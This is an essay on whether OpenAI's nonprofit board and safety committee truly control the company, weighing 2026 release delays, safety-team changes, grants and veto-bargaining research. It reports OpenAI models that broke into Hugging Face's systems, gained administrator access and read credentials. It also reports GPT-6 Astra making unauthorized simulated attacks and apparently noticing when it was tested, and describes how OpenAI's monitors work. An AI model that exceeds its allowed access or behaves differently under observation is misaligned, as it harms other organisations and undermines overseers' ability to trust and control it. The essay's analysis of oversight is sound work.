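| Delay or pause | Who announced it | Stated reason | Known cost | Committee named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, July 2025 | Altman | More safety tests | About three weeks, for a free model | No |
| Training pause after the Hugging Face incident, summer 2026 | OpenAI | To secure research systems and extend monitoring | Two weeks of some training, longer for the largest run | No |
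| GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026 | OpenAI | Critical cybersecurity capability | Unknown, because there was no public launch date | No |
| Second training pause, September 2026 | OpenAI | A model's unauthorized internet access | About 11 days of training and evaluation | Only as a general overseer |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI, through Jain | Poor results on alignment tests | A missed October launch | No known role |

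### Other possible causes

Each of these delays has plausible causes besides the nonprofit. The people who test the models may have objected first. Jain's team had the results for GPT-6.1, and a company that has recently lost several safety leaders may not want to overrule the ones who remain. Staff objections can stop a release without the board, as long as the chief executive listens to them.

The US government was also involved in OpenAI's releases by the summer of 2026. *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026) reported in June that the company would comply with a voluntary executive order on such reviews. Three weeks later, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns, with access approved customer by customer (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*).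 The government appears to have been less involved in the Astra delay. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans. However, a company that expects the government to ask for a delay may prefer to announce one first.

The Hugging Face incident created legal risks as well. OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems, and Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. California's AI safety law, SB 53, also lets the state penalize a company that doesn't follow its own published safety framework. Lawyers could have recommended a pause to limit further damage, and any company in this position would probably have taken that advice, even without a nonprofit above it.

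Concern for its reputation could have given OpenAI reasons both to shelve GPT-6.1 and to release it. A second serious incident would have frightened customers and investors shortly before a planned share offering. But talk of danger can also frighten investors, and Jackson saw signs that it already was. He cited this against the suspicion that OpenAI had shelved the model as a publicity stunt.

Finally, management may have wanted the delays for its own reasons. OpenAI and its main competitors had signed a joint letter on "pacing" AI development, and Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some releases, though neither was stopping. On the day of the GPT-6.1 news, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. Managers who publicly argue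 for such rules might well have shelved a model with bad test results without the board's involvement.

The delays of 2026 had so many other causes that they hardly change the estimate of the nonprofit's control. If a company with GPT-6.1's test results would have shelved the model with probability 0.90 under real nonprofit control and 0.80 under nominal control, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1, which would raise a 50% estimate of real control to about 53%. The delays are better evidence of whether OpenAI's management will give up revenue for safety, and on that question they are fairly encouraging.

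### The case that the system worked

OpenAI can cite Astra as a case in which its release process worked as designed. The company identified the model as a Critical risk, delayed it, added safeguards and tested them before release. According to *Path to Astra*, the model refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to bypass its cybersecurity restrictions, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests modeled on the Hugging Face incident, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems 56% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, while Astra never tried to.

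A few weeks later the company shelved a model that fell short. Kolter testified that the nonprofit's committee had delayed other models before these events. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. On this view, a board doesn't need to overrule managers who already behave responsibly, and the committee's existence may be one reason they do.

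This is reasonable evidence for OpenAI's safety process but weaker evidence of nonprofit control, because management would have run the same tests and could have made the same decisions even if the committee had no power. The evidence also depends heavily on OpenAI's own measurements. OpenAI called GPT-6 Astra its "most aligned model to date".

After the release, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. The model often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, so it may behave differently in real use. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment testing team, still found the results concerning because the model had also attacked targets that it described as real.

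The disagreement matters because the committee learns about models largely from the company. If the directors saw only OpenAI's results before the release, they had little reason to ask for a delay. They were in a better position to disagree with management if they also had the institute's findings or asked for similar tests. OpenAI has not said what the committee saw.

### What the committee knew before the incident

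Critics put more weight on decisions made before the Hugging Face incident than on the pauses that followed it. Not For Private Gain's September 2026 report points to several moments when OpenAI could have stopped the tests. On 27 June, the company's responders connected suspicious activity to a test but advised that stopping it "was not required". On 4 July the models' activity crashed an internal server, and three days later OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. It has acknowledged that its software for monitoring the models' written reasoning wasn't running on the tests involved. The company took about a week to realize that its models had attacked Hugging Face, and did so only after Hugging Face disclosed the attack.

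Because the committee's authority covers development as well as release, it could have demanded a halt. Not For Private Gain says it doesn't know whether the committee had any part in these decisions or whether anyone had told it about earlier failures to contain models. Kolter's testimony can't settle either question because he testified on 12 May, the same day the unauthorized activity began, according to a later account by OpenAI researchers.

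The possible explanations have different implications for control. If the company didn't tell the committee, the committee's right to halt the tests was useless at the time, because it didn't know there was anything to stop. If the committee knew about the problem and agreed that the tests could continue, its judgment was poor, but that wouldn't show it lacked power. If it asked for a halt and management went ahead anyway, its control over testing was only nominal. No evidence has emerged that it asked for a halt.

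It seems most likely that the committee didn't know about the problem in the early weeks. OpenAI staff had noticed some of the activity in May but didn't understand its significance, and a committee of outside directors can hardly learn what the company's own staff don't know. By late June and early July, the company had identified a problem and decided to continue, so a committee with good access to information might have heard about it then.

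Not For Private Gain also lists releases that could have given the committee reason to object. Some critics claim that OpenAI broke California's AI safety laws when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI rated another model, Astra, Critical and prepared to release it before finishing an update it had promised to its Preparedness Framework. The update was due before any model reached the Critical level, because the framework didn't yet specify the safeguards such a model would need. OpenAI added safeguards in the meantime, but Not For Private Gain argues that it was improvising them.

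The committee could have made the revised framework a condition of Astra's release. It may have decided that the safeguards were good enough, or it may never have raised the issue. A release is stronger evidence that the committee lacks power if the directors are known to have opposed it, and there is no public record that they opposed either release.

### OpenAI's statements of November 2026

On 18 November OpenAI published a fuller account of its process, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. As 日本時事新聞 describes it, the document divides a model's progress into three stages:

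- research in isolated environments;
- use by OpenAI's employees outside those environments;
- release to the public.

A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. If the evidence of safety is too weak, the company may stop training or decide not to release the model. The nonprofit's safety committee oversees the decisions at each stage, and the Safety Advisory Group may examine them.

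This is close to the division of labor in the Preparedness Framework, under which the committee "provides oversight" of management's decisions. The new description confirms that the committee's role begins before a model is ready for release, which would cover tests like those behind the Hugging Face incident. But oversight is weaker than approval, and the term leaves open whether a model can move to the next stage without the committee's agreement.

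The same document also covers public disclosure of safety incidents. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose one, and if people disagree, the Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of company staff, ordinarily makes the final decision. The committee could presumably insist on disclosure if that counted as a safety matter.

On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable AI systems may become before developers prove that their safeguards are adequate. The proposal appeared in *People must remain in control of the future*, which they signed together with OpenAI. They also said that OpenAI's pause in training and evaluation put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an analysis on ai-today.org.

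The statement is evidence that the pause was expensive, which is one of the conditions for a good test of the nonprofit's control. But it also makes it less likely that management and the committee disagreed, since the two executives defended the pause as their own policy. They might have done the same after losing an argument with the committee, because few chief executives would want to publicize that before a share offering.

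## Moving money, computing power and staff toward safety

Safety research at an AI company competes with products for chips, engineers and money. At OpenAI, for example, research on whether models deceive people uses chips that could otherwise serve ChatGPT customers. The nonprofit board would show real control if it made the company move some of these resources to safety against management's wishes. The nonprofit's own grants don't test this, because it can make them without management's agreement.

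OpenAI doesn't regularly publish how much computing power or how many people it assigns to safety. Outsiders mostly learn about this when the company makes a promise, reorganizes a team or announces a new cost.

### The 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team to find ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this problem over the next four years. Ilya Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment.

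The pledge was a share of a fixed amount, so it would matter less as the company grew. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and had 1,000 units four years later. The promised 20 units would then be only 2% of its capacity, down from 20%.

Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never received anything close to 20%. Its sources said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips, and that nobody had told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year, in which case OpenAI hadn't yet broken its promise.

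Sutskever and Leike left that month, and OpenAI moved the rest of the team into other research groups. Leike wrote on X that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to "shiny products". Altman agreed that the company had more to do. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published what the team received.

No public account credits the nonprofit board with the pledge or describes an attempt to enforce it. The board could have enforced it, because until October 2025 it had the power to overrule any of the company's spending decisions. It also had a good source of information in Sutskever, who was a director until November 2023. The board set up its safety committee the same month the team ended, but there is no public sign that the committee asked for the missing computing power.

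The lapsed pledge counts somewhat against real control. A powerful board might still have let it lapse, for example because it thought other teams could do the research better. If the probability of a lapse were 0.60 under real control and 0.80 under nominal control (invented numbers), the likelihood ratio would be 0.75, which would lower a 50% estimate of real control to about 43%. Evidence that the directors had demanded the chips and management had refused would lower the estimate much further.

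### Closing and merging safety teams

OpenAI has reorganized its safety work several times since then. In October 2024 it closed its AGI Readiness team, which had advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. In July 2026 it moved its safety staff back into its research organization, according to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026).

The most disputed change came at the end of that month, when the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. An OpenAI spokesperson denied this, telling TNW that the team still existed and that the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement. All of them reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times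 has not withdrawn its report.

The two accounts agree that senior staff in existing teams are now responsible for separate subjects, such as biological and cyber risks. They also agree that Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, now works on the implications of AI that improves itself. Nobody appears to have lost a job. So part of the disagreement is about whether people with separate subjects and a common boss still count as one team.

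The change could help or hurt safety. TNW notes that specialists who work beside the engineers may be better placed to act on a warning than a central office. But there may no longer be one team responsible for the overall picture. That could make the safety committee's work harder, because its members depend on the company's staff for information and would have to question several groups instead of one. Jain may be able to give them an overview.

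Published accounts don't show whether the nonprofit board or its safety committee supported splitting up the Preparedness team, opposed it or knew about it beforehand. OpenAI, which was preparing to sell shares, described the change as streamlining. Staffing isn't among the six matters that need the nonprofit's written approval, but the safety committee oversees the company's safety practices and could plausibly have objected. Keeping the team together against management's wishes would have been an override.

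Outsiders also can't tell from a team's closure whether the company is spending less on safety. OpenAI could close a group of 20 people and assign 40 people elsewhere to the same work. An outsider would need to know how many staff and how much computing power were devoted to safety before and after each change, and OpenAI has published neither figure.

### The cost of monitoring

The clearest known shift of company resources toward safety came in August 2026, after OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI expanded the software that monitors its models during training and testing. Monitoring had concentrated on the work the company considered riskiest. It now covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools, such as software that runs code. It also covers all other use of Astra with tools.

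Detectors inspect a model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. The investigators examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior or attempts to defeat safeguards.

OpenAI estimates that its safety monitoring takes roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, although the amount varies widely between tasks. Inference means running a model to produce output, rather than training it. The figure is therefore not 20% of all OpenAI's computing power, and its resemblance to the 2023 pledge is a coincidence. If the company had 100 units of computing power and used 30 for inference that it monitored, the monitoring would take another 6. A spokesperson told The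 Register that the figure reflects internal research, according to TNW's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, which suggests that it leaves out the work of answering ChatGPT customers.

Computing power is expensive, so this is a real sacrifice for as long as OpenAI keeps the rules. But the company's announcement doesn't credit the nonprofit board or the safety committee. Management also had its own reasons to want better monitoring, whoever controlled the company. Not For Private Gain recounts that during the incident, the models gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's internal systems and read hundreds of its stored credentials.

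The committee may still have affected the details. For example, management could have proposed monitoring only Astra, and the committee could have insisted on including less capable models. The final rules alone are not good evidence of this, but two drafts dated before and after a committee meeting would be.

### What the nonprofit owns and gives away

OpenAI's nonprofit started 2025 with about $14 million on hand and ended it as the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the nonprofit's 2025 tax filing. On 31 December, the nonprofit held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares.

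The OpenAI Foundation gave away about $41 million in 2025, or roughly 0.025% of those assets. The comparison is a little unfair, because the nonprofit received its new stake only at the end of October. In 2024 it gave $7.5 million, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026).

Nearly all the nonprofit's grant money in 2025 appears to have gone to community groups. In December it announced $40.5 million for more than 200 organizations working on subjects such as civic engagement, AI literacy and job training. Don Howard, head of the James Irvine Foundation, a California grantmaker, called this "embarrassingly small" given OpenAI's resources. Some earlier grants supported AI safety research. Kindora's *Apply for Support for Community-Led Hackathons*, an entry in a database of funders, lists two to the Center for AI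 Safety and one to Harvard University.

The OpenAI Foundation's giving increased sharply in 2026. In March, Taylor announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that the nonprofit expected to invest at least $1 billion over the next year in medical research, jobs, AI resilience and community programs. By early December it had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The nonprofit has also pledged $25 billion for curing diseases and AI resilience but has given no timetable for the spending, which would take 25 years at $1 billion a year.

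Not For Private Gain argues that the pace is slow. It put the nonprofit's stake at close to $200 billion in September 2026, and $1 billion is 0.5% of that. American private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which on $200 billion would be $10 billion. The rule doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which is legally a public charity despite its name. But critics see a mismatch between the nonprofit's pace and its leaders' predictions. Altman had said he expected that by the end of 2026 the company would have an internal system he would call AGI, which would leave little time to prepare.

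The slow start has practical causes. The nonprofit's wealth consists mostly of shares in a private company, so it would have to sell about a twentieth of its holdings, or borrow against them, to give away $10 billion. It made its first full-time hires only in March. A new team that tried to spend ten times as much in its first year might have spent much of it badly.

### How much has gone to AI safety

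The nonprofit funds safety work through its AI Resilience program. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, left the company's research side to run it. In June 2026, he wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the program was finalizing more than $130 million in grants. The program has four areas: biological threats, cybersecurity, AI's effects on young people, and "AI model safety", which concerns whether models are truthful, reliable and under human control.

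For comparison, *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*, a profile of Zaremba in Sources, gives the amounts for Alzheimer's disease and economic research. Mahajan and Trefethen's *Public Data for Health* (2026) gives the figures for health data, and the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) gives those for community groups.

| Purpose | Amount | Announced in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI against Alzheimer's disease | $100 million | April |
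| Research on jobs and the economy | $250 million | June |
| AI resilience, all four areas | More than $130 million | June |
| Public data for health research | More than $125 million | September |
| Community nonprofits | $50 million | October |

These grants total at least $655 million, about a fifth of it for AI resilience. Zaremba's essay doesn't name the recipients or give the amount for each of the four areas. If the areas received equal shares, AI model safety would get about $33 million, or roughly 3% of the $1 billion that the nonprofit has committed, but the true figure could be much higher or lower. In August the OpenAI Foundation was still looking for a "founding grantmaker" for this work, according to its job advertisement *Program Officer, AI Model Safety*.

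The grants could eventually help the board control the company. The nonprofit plans to fund independent testing of AI models, which would give the safety committee a source of information besides OpenAI. Nothing public indicates that the committee has used such results.

### When the nonprofit pays instead of the company

Management could also persuade the nonprofit to pay costs that the company would otherwise bear. That would be evidence against the board's control, because a board that directed management would have little reason to use charitable assets this way.

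In June 2026, the nonprofit became a founding partner of RAISE US, a national organization that will help American workers adapt to AI. Amazon, Anthropic and Microsoft also became partners, but they appeared to pay from their ordinary business funds. Helping workers adapt fits the nonprofit's announced purposes, so its directors may have chosen the project on its merits. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that they may instead have paid for something the company would have funded to improve its public image. Catherine Bracy, who runs the nonprofit TechEquity, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the whole foundation was "a glorified corporate social responsibility program".

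A much larger case could follow from OpenAI's proposal that several AI companies each give the Trump administration a 5% equity stake. OpenAI hasn't said whose shares it would use. If it issued new shares equal to 5% of the enlarged total, every existing owner's stake would shrink slightly, and the nonprofit's would fall from 26% to 24.7%. If the nonprofit supplied all the shares, its stake would fall to 21% and the other owners' stakes would stay the same.

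The directors' choice between these arrangements would be informative because the interests of the nonprofit and the investors would clearly conflict. If management asked the nonprofit to supply the shares and the board refused, that would be fairly good evidence of real control. If the board instead gave away almost a fifth of the nonprofit's stake to protect other shareholders, that would be hard to explain as a decision made for the charity.

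### Who watches the company for the nonprofit

The restructuring agreements give the nonprofit one direct way to move the company's resources, through its right to receive staff, research, models and tools free of charge. The safety committee could use this right to ask for 30 of OpenAI's researchers to check the company's safety tests. Management would probably rather keep them on its own projects, so its response would be a good test of control.

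It isn't known whether the board has ever made such a request, and the contract that sets out the company's support is not public. Not For Private Gain reported in September 2026 that there was no public evidence of staff dedicated to overseeing the company, although the nonprofit had hired people for grantmaking and general operations. It rated OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with this part of the agreements. That rating is based on limited public information. Some company employees may support the safety committee without any announcement, and the committee may also hire outside experts.

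At the trial in Elon Musk's lawsuit, a lawyer asked Bret Taylor whether OpenAI's nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. Taylor indicated that it didn't, and said that the company was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety". He said the nonprofit was "not a research organization" but a "grantmaking organization".

Taylor's answer is accurate about research, since the company has the laboratories and nobody expects the nonprofit to build its own. But the nonprofit is also supposed to check whether the company's work is safe enough, and his description, as Not For Private Gain quotes it, leaves that out. He may have been answering a narrow question. The remark is still discouraging from the person who leads the nonprofit's board, because directors who see their organization mainly as a source of grants are less likely to demand staff from the company or overrule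 its managers.

The nonprofit's hiring fits Taylor's description. The five people he named in March took jobs in medical research, AI resilience, civil society, finance and operations, and three of them had worked at OpenAI. On 20 August the OpenAI Foundation announced more than 20 openings and called its team "still small". It named roles including heads of Alzheimer's research, grant operations and talent, but none for overseeing the company. Taylor said in March that the board was looking for an executive director. The nonprofit still had no chief executive in September and doesn't appear to have announced one since.

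The most important later appointment was Paul Christiano's, on 9 September. His technical experience should help the safety committee judge what the company tells it. The OpenAI Foundation described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. But he is a director with other work, not a full-time employee, and OpenAI runs too many tests for him to check each one personally.

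A job listed in OpenAI Foundation's *Open roles* offers some evidence of how the nonprofit deals with the company day to day. The person hired would "build and manage the partnership" with the company over access to models and computing power. The job mainly concerns resources for the nonprofit's charitable programs, and some of those resources may go beyond what the company must supply for free. But "partnership" suggests two organizations negotiating terms, while the restructuring agreements let the nonprofit's board decide what it reasonably needs.

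The nonprofit can afford to hire people to oversee the company. Twenty specialists at $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, or 2% of what it committed to grants in 2026. In the earlier example based on Aghion and Tirole's model, if a staff of specialists enabled the board to judge 50% of decisions instead of 20%, the share in which management's choice prevails would fall from 72% to 45%.

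## Why the absence of visible conflict is ambiguous

Since Sam Altman's return in November 2023, outsiders have seen no open fight between OpenAI's nonprofit board and its management. A board that managers take seriously could produce this record, and so could a board that they ignore. At least four explanations fit:

- Management gives way in advance. It expects the board to object to some plans, so it changes them or never proposes them.
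- The board gives way. Some directors have objections but keep quiet because they expect to lose.
- The two sides agree, perhaps because whoever chose the directors picked people who already thought like management.
- They disagree in private, and outsiders never hear about it.

These explanations can be true at the same time. The same directors might insist on safety tests, give way on contracts and agree with management about hiring.

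The board has real control over a plan if management changes or drops it because it expects the board to object, but only nominal control if the directors keep quiet because they expect to lose. If the board and management simply agree, the board's control could be real or nominal. If they disagree in private, who won is evidence of which it is.

### Anticipated reactions

Carl Friedrich, a political scientist at Harvard, described a "rule of anticipated reactions" in the 1930s. People adjust their behavior to what they expect a powerful person to do, so that person may never have to give an order. This kind of influence leaves few traces to observe.

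Suppose OpenAI's safety committee once refused to approve a model until managers tested whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. For the next model, managers run those tests before they ask for approval, and the committee approves the release within an hour. The minutes record a short meeting and a unanimous vote, although managers ran the tests only because of the committee.

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz used a similar idea to criticize Robert Dahl's method of studying who wins open disagreements. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), they argued that people also exercise power by keeping issues from coming up. They imagined a professor who plans to attack an old policy at the next faculty meeting but then says nothing. He may fear seeming disloyal or being alone, or he may expect his colleagues to bury the proposal. A researcher who studied only the faculty's decisions would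 find nothing to record.

A manager may drop a launch before proposing it because of how the directors might react, and a director may keep quiet about an objection because of how the managers might react. Bachrach and Baratz recommended looking first at an institution's customs and procedures, and at who benefits from them. At a company, this would include finding out who writes the board's agenda and how long before a launch the directors receive the test results.

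### The dispute over Congress and the Federal Trade Commission

In the 1980s, political scientists argued about whether the US Congress controls federal agencies. Congress rarely held hearings on what agencies did and usually gave their budgets and appointments little attention, so many scholars concluded that the agencies ran themselves.

In *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982) and a longer article, *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983), Barry Weingast and Mark Moran replied that the same evidence fits a Congress that is firmly in charge. Congressional committees can reward agencies through their budgets, influence who runs them and punish them with hostile hearings. Hearings take a lot of work, so committees save them for agencies that don't do what they want. The better the threat of punishment works as a "club behind the door", the less often a committee needs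 to carry it out.

The lack of hearings fit both theories, so Weingast and Moran didn't treat it as proof of control and looked for evidence that would fit only one. They studied the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and antitrust laws and had a reputation in the late 1970s for being out of control. If the senators on its oversight subcommittee controlled it, the mix of cases it brought should have followed their preferences.

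They measured those preferences with the ratings that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal group, gave senators' votes. Between 1964 and 1976, when the subcommittee's ratings were higher, a larger share of cases came under the Truth in Lending Act, a newer consumer law, and a smaller share under the Robinson-Patman Act, an older law that protected small businesses.

The theory also gave a different explanation of why Congress publicly attacked the FTC in 1979 and soon halted several of its investigations. On this account, the agency couldn't adjust quickly enough to its new overseers, whereas most observers thought Congress had finally caught up with a runaway agency. Weingast and Moran pointed out that only two of the subcommittee's six members in 1977 had served on it the year before. Its average rating fell from 57 to 26 between 1977 and 1979, while the whole Senate's fell only from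 46 to 38. The FTC was still working on cases that the previous members had wanted.

*Politics and Economic Inefficiency*, a set of letters to *Regulation*, the magazine that published the 1982 article, includes two critical replies. Robert Katzmann of the Brookings Institution wrote that Congress had left the FTC alone because its committees thought the agency was doing well. He added that public attitudes to regulation and the skill of business lobbyists had changed along with the subcommittee. Paul Chassy of Catholic University attributed the drop in Robinson-Patman cases mainly to the departure of an FTC chairman. He also wrote that Senator Wendell Ford, who chaired the subcommittee from 1977, had a low rating but a good record on consumer protection.

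Terry Moe, another political scientist, made a more basic objection in 1987. He argued that the silence Weingast and Moran found compatible with control fits a lack of control just as well. An agency might please legislators for its own reasons, such as its staff's professional standards, and legislators who like the results have no reason to step in. Whittington and Carpenter, in *Executive Power in American Institutional Development* (2003), quote Moe's remark that this kind of control "may make legislators happy" but explains little about why agencies act as they do.

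Scholars had debated whether Congress delegated its power, letting others act but keeping control, or abdicated it. Whittington and Carpenter add a possibility this debate had neglected, which they call acquiescence. A president has a separate source of power, and Congress may let him have his way because it can't easily stop him. OpenAI's management also had its own source of power in November 2023, when most of the staff threatened to leave with Altman. Directors who remember that may acquiesce in decisions they would otherwise oppose.

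Later evidence suggests that overseers with real power do leave some traces. Brian Feinstein's *Congress in the Administrative State* analyzes more than 14,000 agency actions that could have led to hearings. Hearings were most likely where Congress could most credibly threaten new legislation, although they should have been rarest there if credible threats made them unnecessary. The actions that led to hearings were also 18.5% less likely to recur than similar ones that didn't. A hearing is partly a warning, so these findings don't refute the idea that overseers can keep control through threats they rarely carry out. But they do suggest that a powerful board would at least ask questions and give warnings, even if it rarely vetoed anything.

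### A small veto model

Counting vetoes can mislead. Suppose management wants to release a model after 10 days of safety testing, and the board insists on 30. Management proposes a testing period, and the board approves or vetoes it. After a veto, management has to complete the 30 days of testing and loses another 10 days preparing a new proposal, so the release comes on day 40.

If management knows the board will enforce its limit, it proposes 30 days, because it prefers a release on day 30 to one on day 40. If management knows the board will never enforce the limit, it proposes 10 days and gets them, so the board doesn't use its veto in either case.

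| Situation | Management proposes | Veto? | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| The board will enforce its limit, and management knows this | 30 days | No | Day 30 |
| The board won't enforce its limit, and management knows this | 10 days | No | Day 10 |
| Management also wants 30 days | 30 days | No | Day 30 |
| The board will enforce its limit, but management doubts it | 10 days | Yes | Day 40 |

To tell the strong board from the weak one, an outsider would need to see the proposals and know what management would have done without the board. Managers might propose 30 days because of the board or because they wanted 30 days anyway.

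*Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining* (Cameron and McCarty, 2004) reaches the same conclusion about Congress and the US president. If both sides know each other's preferences, Congress never passes a bill that the president would successfully veto, so there are no vetoes. The president's veto power still changes the content of the laws, so we can't infer how strong that power is from the number of vetoes.

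### When vetoes happen

Vetoes appear in the model once management is unsure whether the board will enforce its limit. Let *p* be the probability management assigns to enforcement. If management proposes 10 days, the expected release date is day 10 × (1 − *p*) + 40 × *p*, which equals 10 + 30*p*. If it proposes 30 days, release on day 30 is certain. If management cares only about the average date, it proposes 10 days when *p* is below two-thirds.

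Suppose management thinks there is a 50% chance that the board means what it says. Proposing 10 days then leads to release on day 25 on average, which is sooner than day 30, so management proposes 10 days, and a board that means what it says has to veto the plan. If management puts the chance at 80%, the average is day 34, so it proposes 30 days and there is no veto. A board with a strong reputation may therefore veto less often than one whose managers are still finding out how strict it is.

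Boards also use a veto less often when it would do more damage. If a veto delayed the release until day 90, the gamble would be worthwhile only when *p* was below 25%. Once the board has vetoed one plan, management knows the limit is real and proposes 30 days from then on. A strong board might therefore have an early dispute and then go years without one.

The example assumes that the board will accept nothing under 30 days, which may be unrealistic if a veto also hurts the board. In Cameron and McCarty's model, the side with the veto accepts any proposal it likes at least as much as the result of a veto. Suppose the directors think 30 days is ideal and dislike a longer wait as much as a shorter one. If a veto would lead to a 40-day wait, they will accept anything between 20 and 40 days, so management can propose 20 and get it. If a veto would lead to a 60-day wait, the directors will accept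 even 10 days, and their veto makes no difference to the outcome.

A damaging veto therefore strengthens the board only if the directors themselves can tolerate the damage. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's directors apparently preferred taking Altman back to losing most of the staff. Directors who expect a similar crisis if they halt a release may approve a plan they think is too hasty.

In Cameron and McCarty's model, a two-thirds majority of the legislature can also overturn a veto. A president may therefore sign a bill he opposes because he knows Congress has the votes to override him. OpenAI's managers have no formal way to overturn the safety committee's decisions, but a threat by senior researchers to resign could have a similar effect.

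### What presidential vetoes show

American presidents have used the veto often enough for researchers to check these ideas. In *The Presidential Veto*, Cameron counts 434 vetoes between 1945 and 1992, or about 2% of the bills Congress passed. The rate was as high as 20% for very important bills passed while the president's party didn't control Congress. Cameron explains that a veto usually requires both a real disagreement and a mistake by Congress about what the president will accept.

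The total also gives important and trivial vetoes the same weight. In June 1947, President Harry Truman vetoed the Taft-Hartley Act, a major labor law, and Congress overrode him. A week later he vetoed a bill to help the legal guardian of a single child, and nobody challenged the veto. A count of a board's interventions would have the same problem if the board often corrected small matters but never won a serious dispute.

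Presidents also threaten vetoes, and they do so very often when another party controls Congress. According to Cameron, these threats appear to be remarkably good at winning concessions. If boards work the same way, they exercise much of their power through warnings that managers obey and outsiders seldom see.

Some vetoes are for show. A party that controls Congress may send the president a popular bill that it expects him to veto, to make him look stubborn to voters. A company could also benefit from a visible dispute with its board. If OpenAI wanted to reassure regulators before selling shares to the public, management could propose an unrealistic launch date and let the safety committee reject it. An isolated veto should therefore be treated as weak evidence of board control if the company gave up nothing important.

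### How often ordinary boards say no

Board meetings are usually confidential, but Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), in *What Do Boards Really Do?*, obtained complete minutes from 11 Israeli companies. The government owned all of nine companies and about half of each of the other two. The minutes covered 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings, spanning a year at each company between 2007 and 2009.

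The boards refused some or all of what the chief executive or other managers wanted in only 2.5% of decisions. The rate was 1% on business matters and 4.5% on personnel and benefits. The directors voted unanimously about 97% of the time. Managers gave them more than one option in only about 1% of decisions.

But the boards were more active than an outsider could tell from their votes. They asked for more information on 8% of the subjects they discussed and took the initiative on 8.1%. In 63% of meetings, they did at least one of these things or didn't vote as the chief executive wanted.

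A vote to approve can look like agreement even when the directors objected and gave way. At two companies, the directors thought the chief executive's proposed budget was much too large. One board demanded cuts and did not approve the original proposal. At the other company, the chief executive replied that the directors' interference was close to a vote of no confidence, and the directors approved the budget.

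At a third company, the chief executive chose a major new business partner and told the board afterward. The directors voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later. Their approval of those papers is very weak evidence of who controlled the choice.

The Israeli companies differ from OpenAI in important ways. Government ministers appointed their directors, their chief executives couldn't sit on the boards, and none of them was developing a potentially dangerous technology. The minutes also don't include conversations outside the meetings. Still, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found results similar to those of earlier studies based on interviews with directors of large American companies. A low rate of open refusal seems normal for boards, so it isn't a special sign of weakness at OpenAI.

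Research from China gives more reason to suspect that silent directors are deferring to management. Since late 2004, the Chinese stock exchanges have required listed companies to disclose independent directors' objections, which are rare. Juan Ma and Tarun Khanna found in a 2016 study that these directors were more likely to object once the chair who had brought them onto the board had left. Objections also clustered in the 60 days before the chair or the objecting director left. If the directors had stayed silent only because they agreed with management, the chair's departure should have made little difference.

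Bret Taylor has chaired OpenAI's board since November 2023. Every other current director of the nonprofit except Adam D'Angelo joined the board while Taylor was chair, or rejoined it in Altman's case. This doesn't show that Taylor chose them for their loyalty, and Paul Christiano's background suggests that the board wanted an expert who could challenge the company. But if several directors began to object soon after Taylor left, their earlier silence would look less like agreement.

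### Disagreements that stay private

Boards also have reasons to hide conflict. A public dispute can frighten investors and staff, and the directors still have to work with the chief executive afterward. At the Israeli companies, four chief executives left or were about to leave during the years in the study. Boards had forced at least two of these departures, which may have looked voluntary from outside. In one case, some directors told the chief executive several times that they wanted a change. The chief executive found another job and received public thanks from the company.

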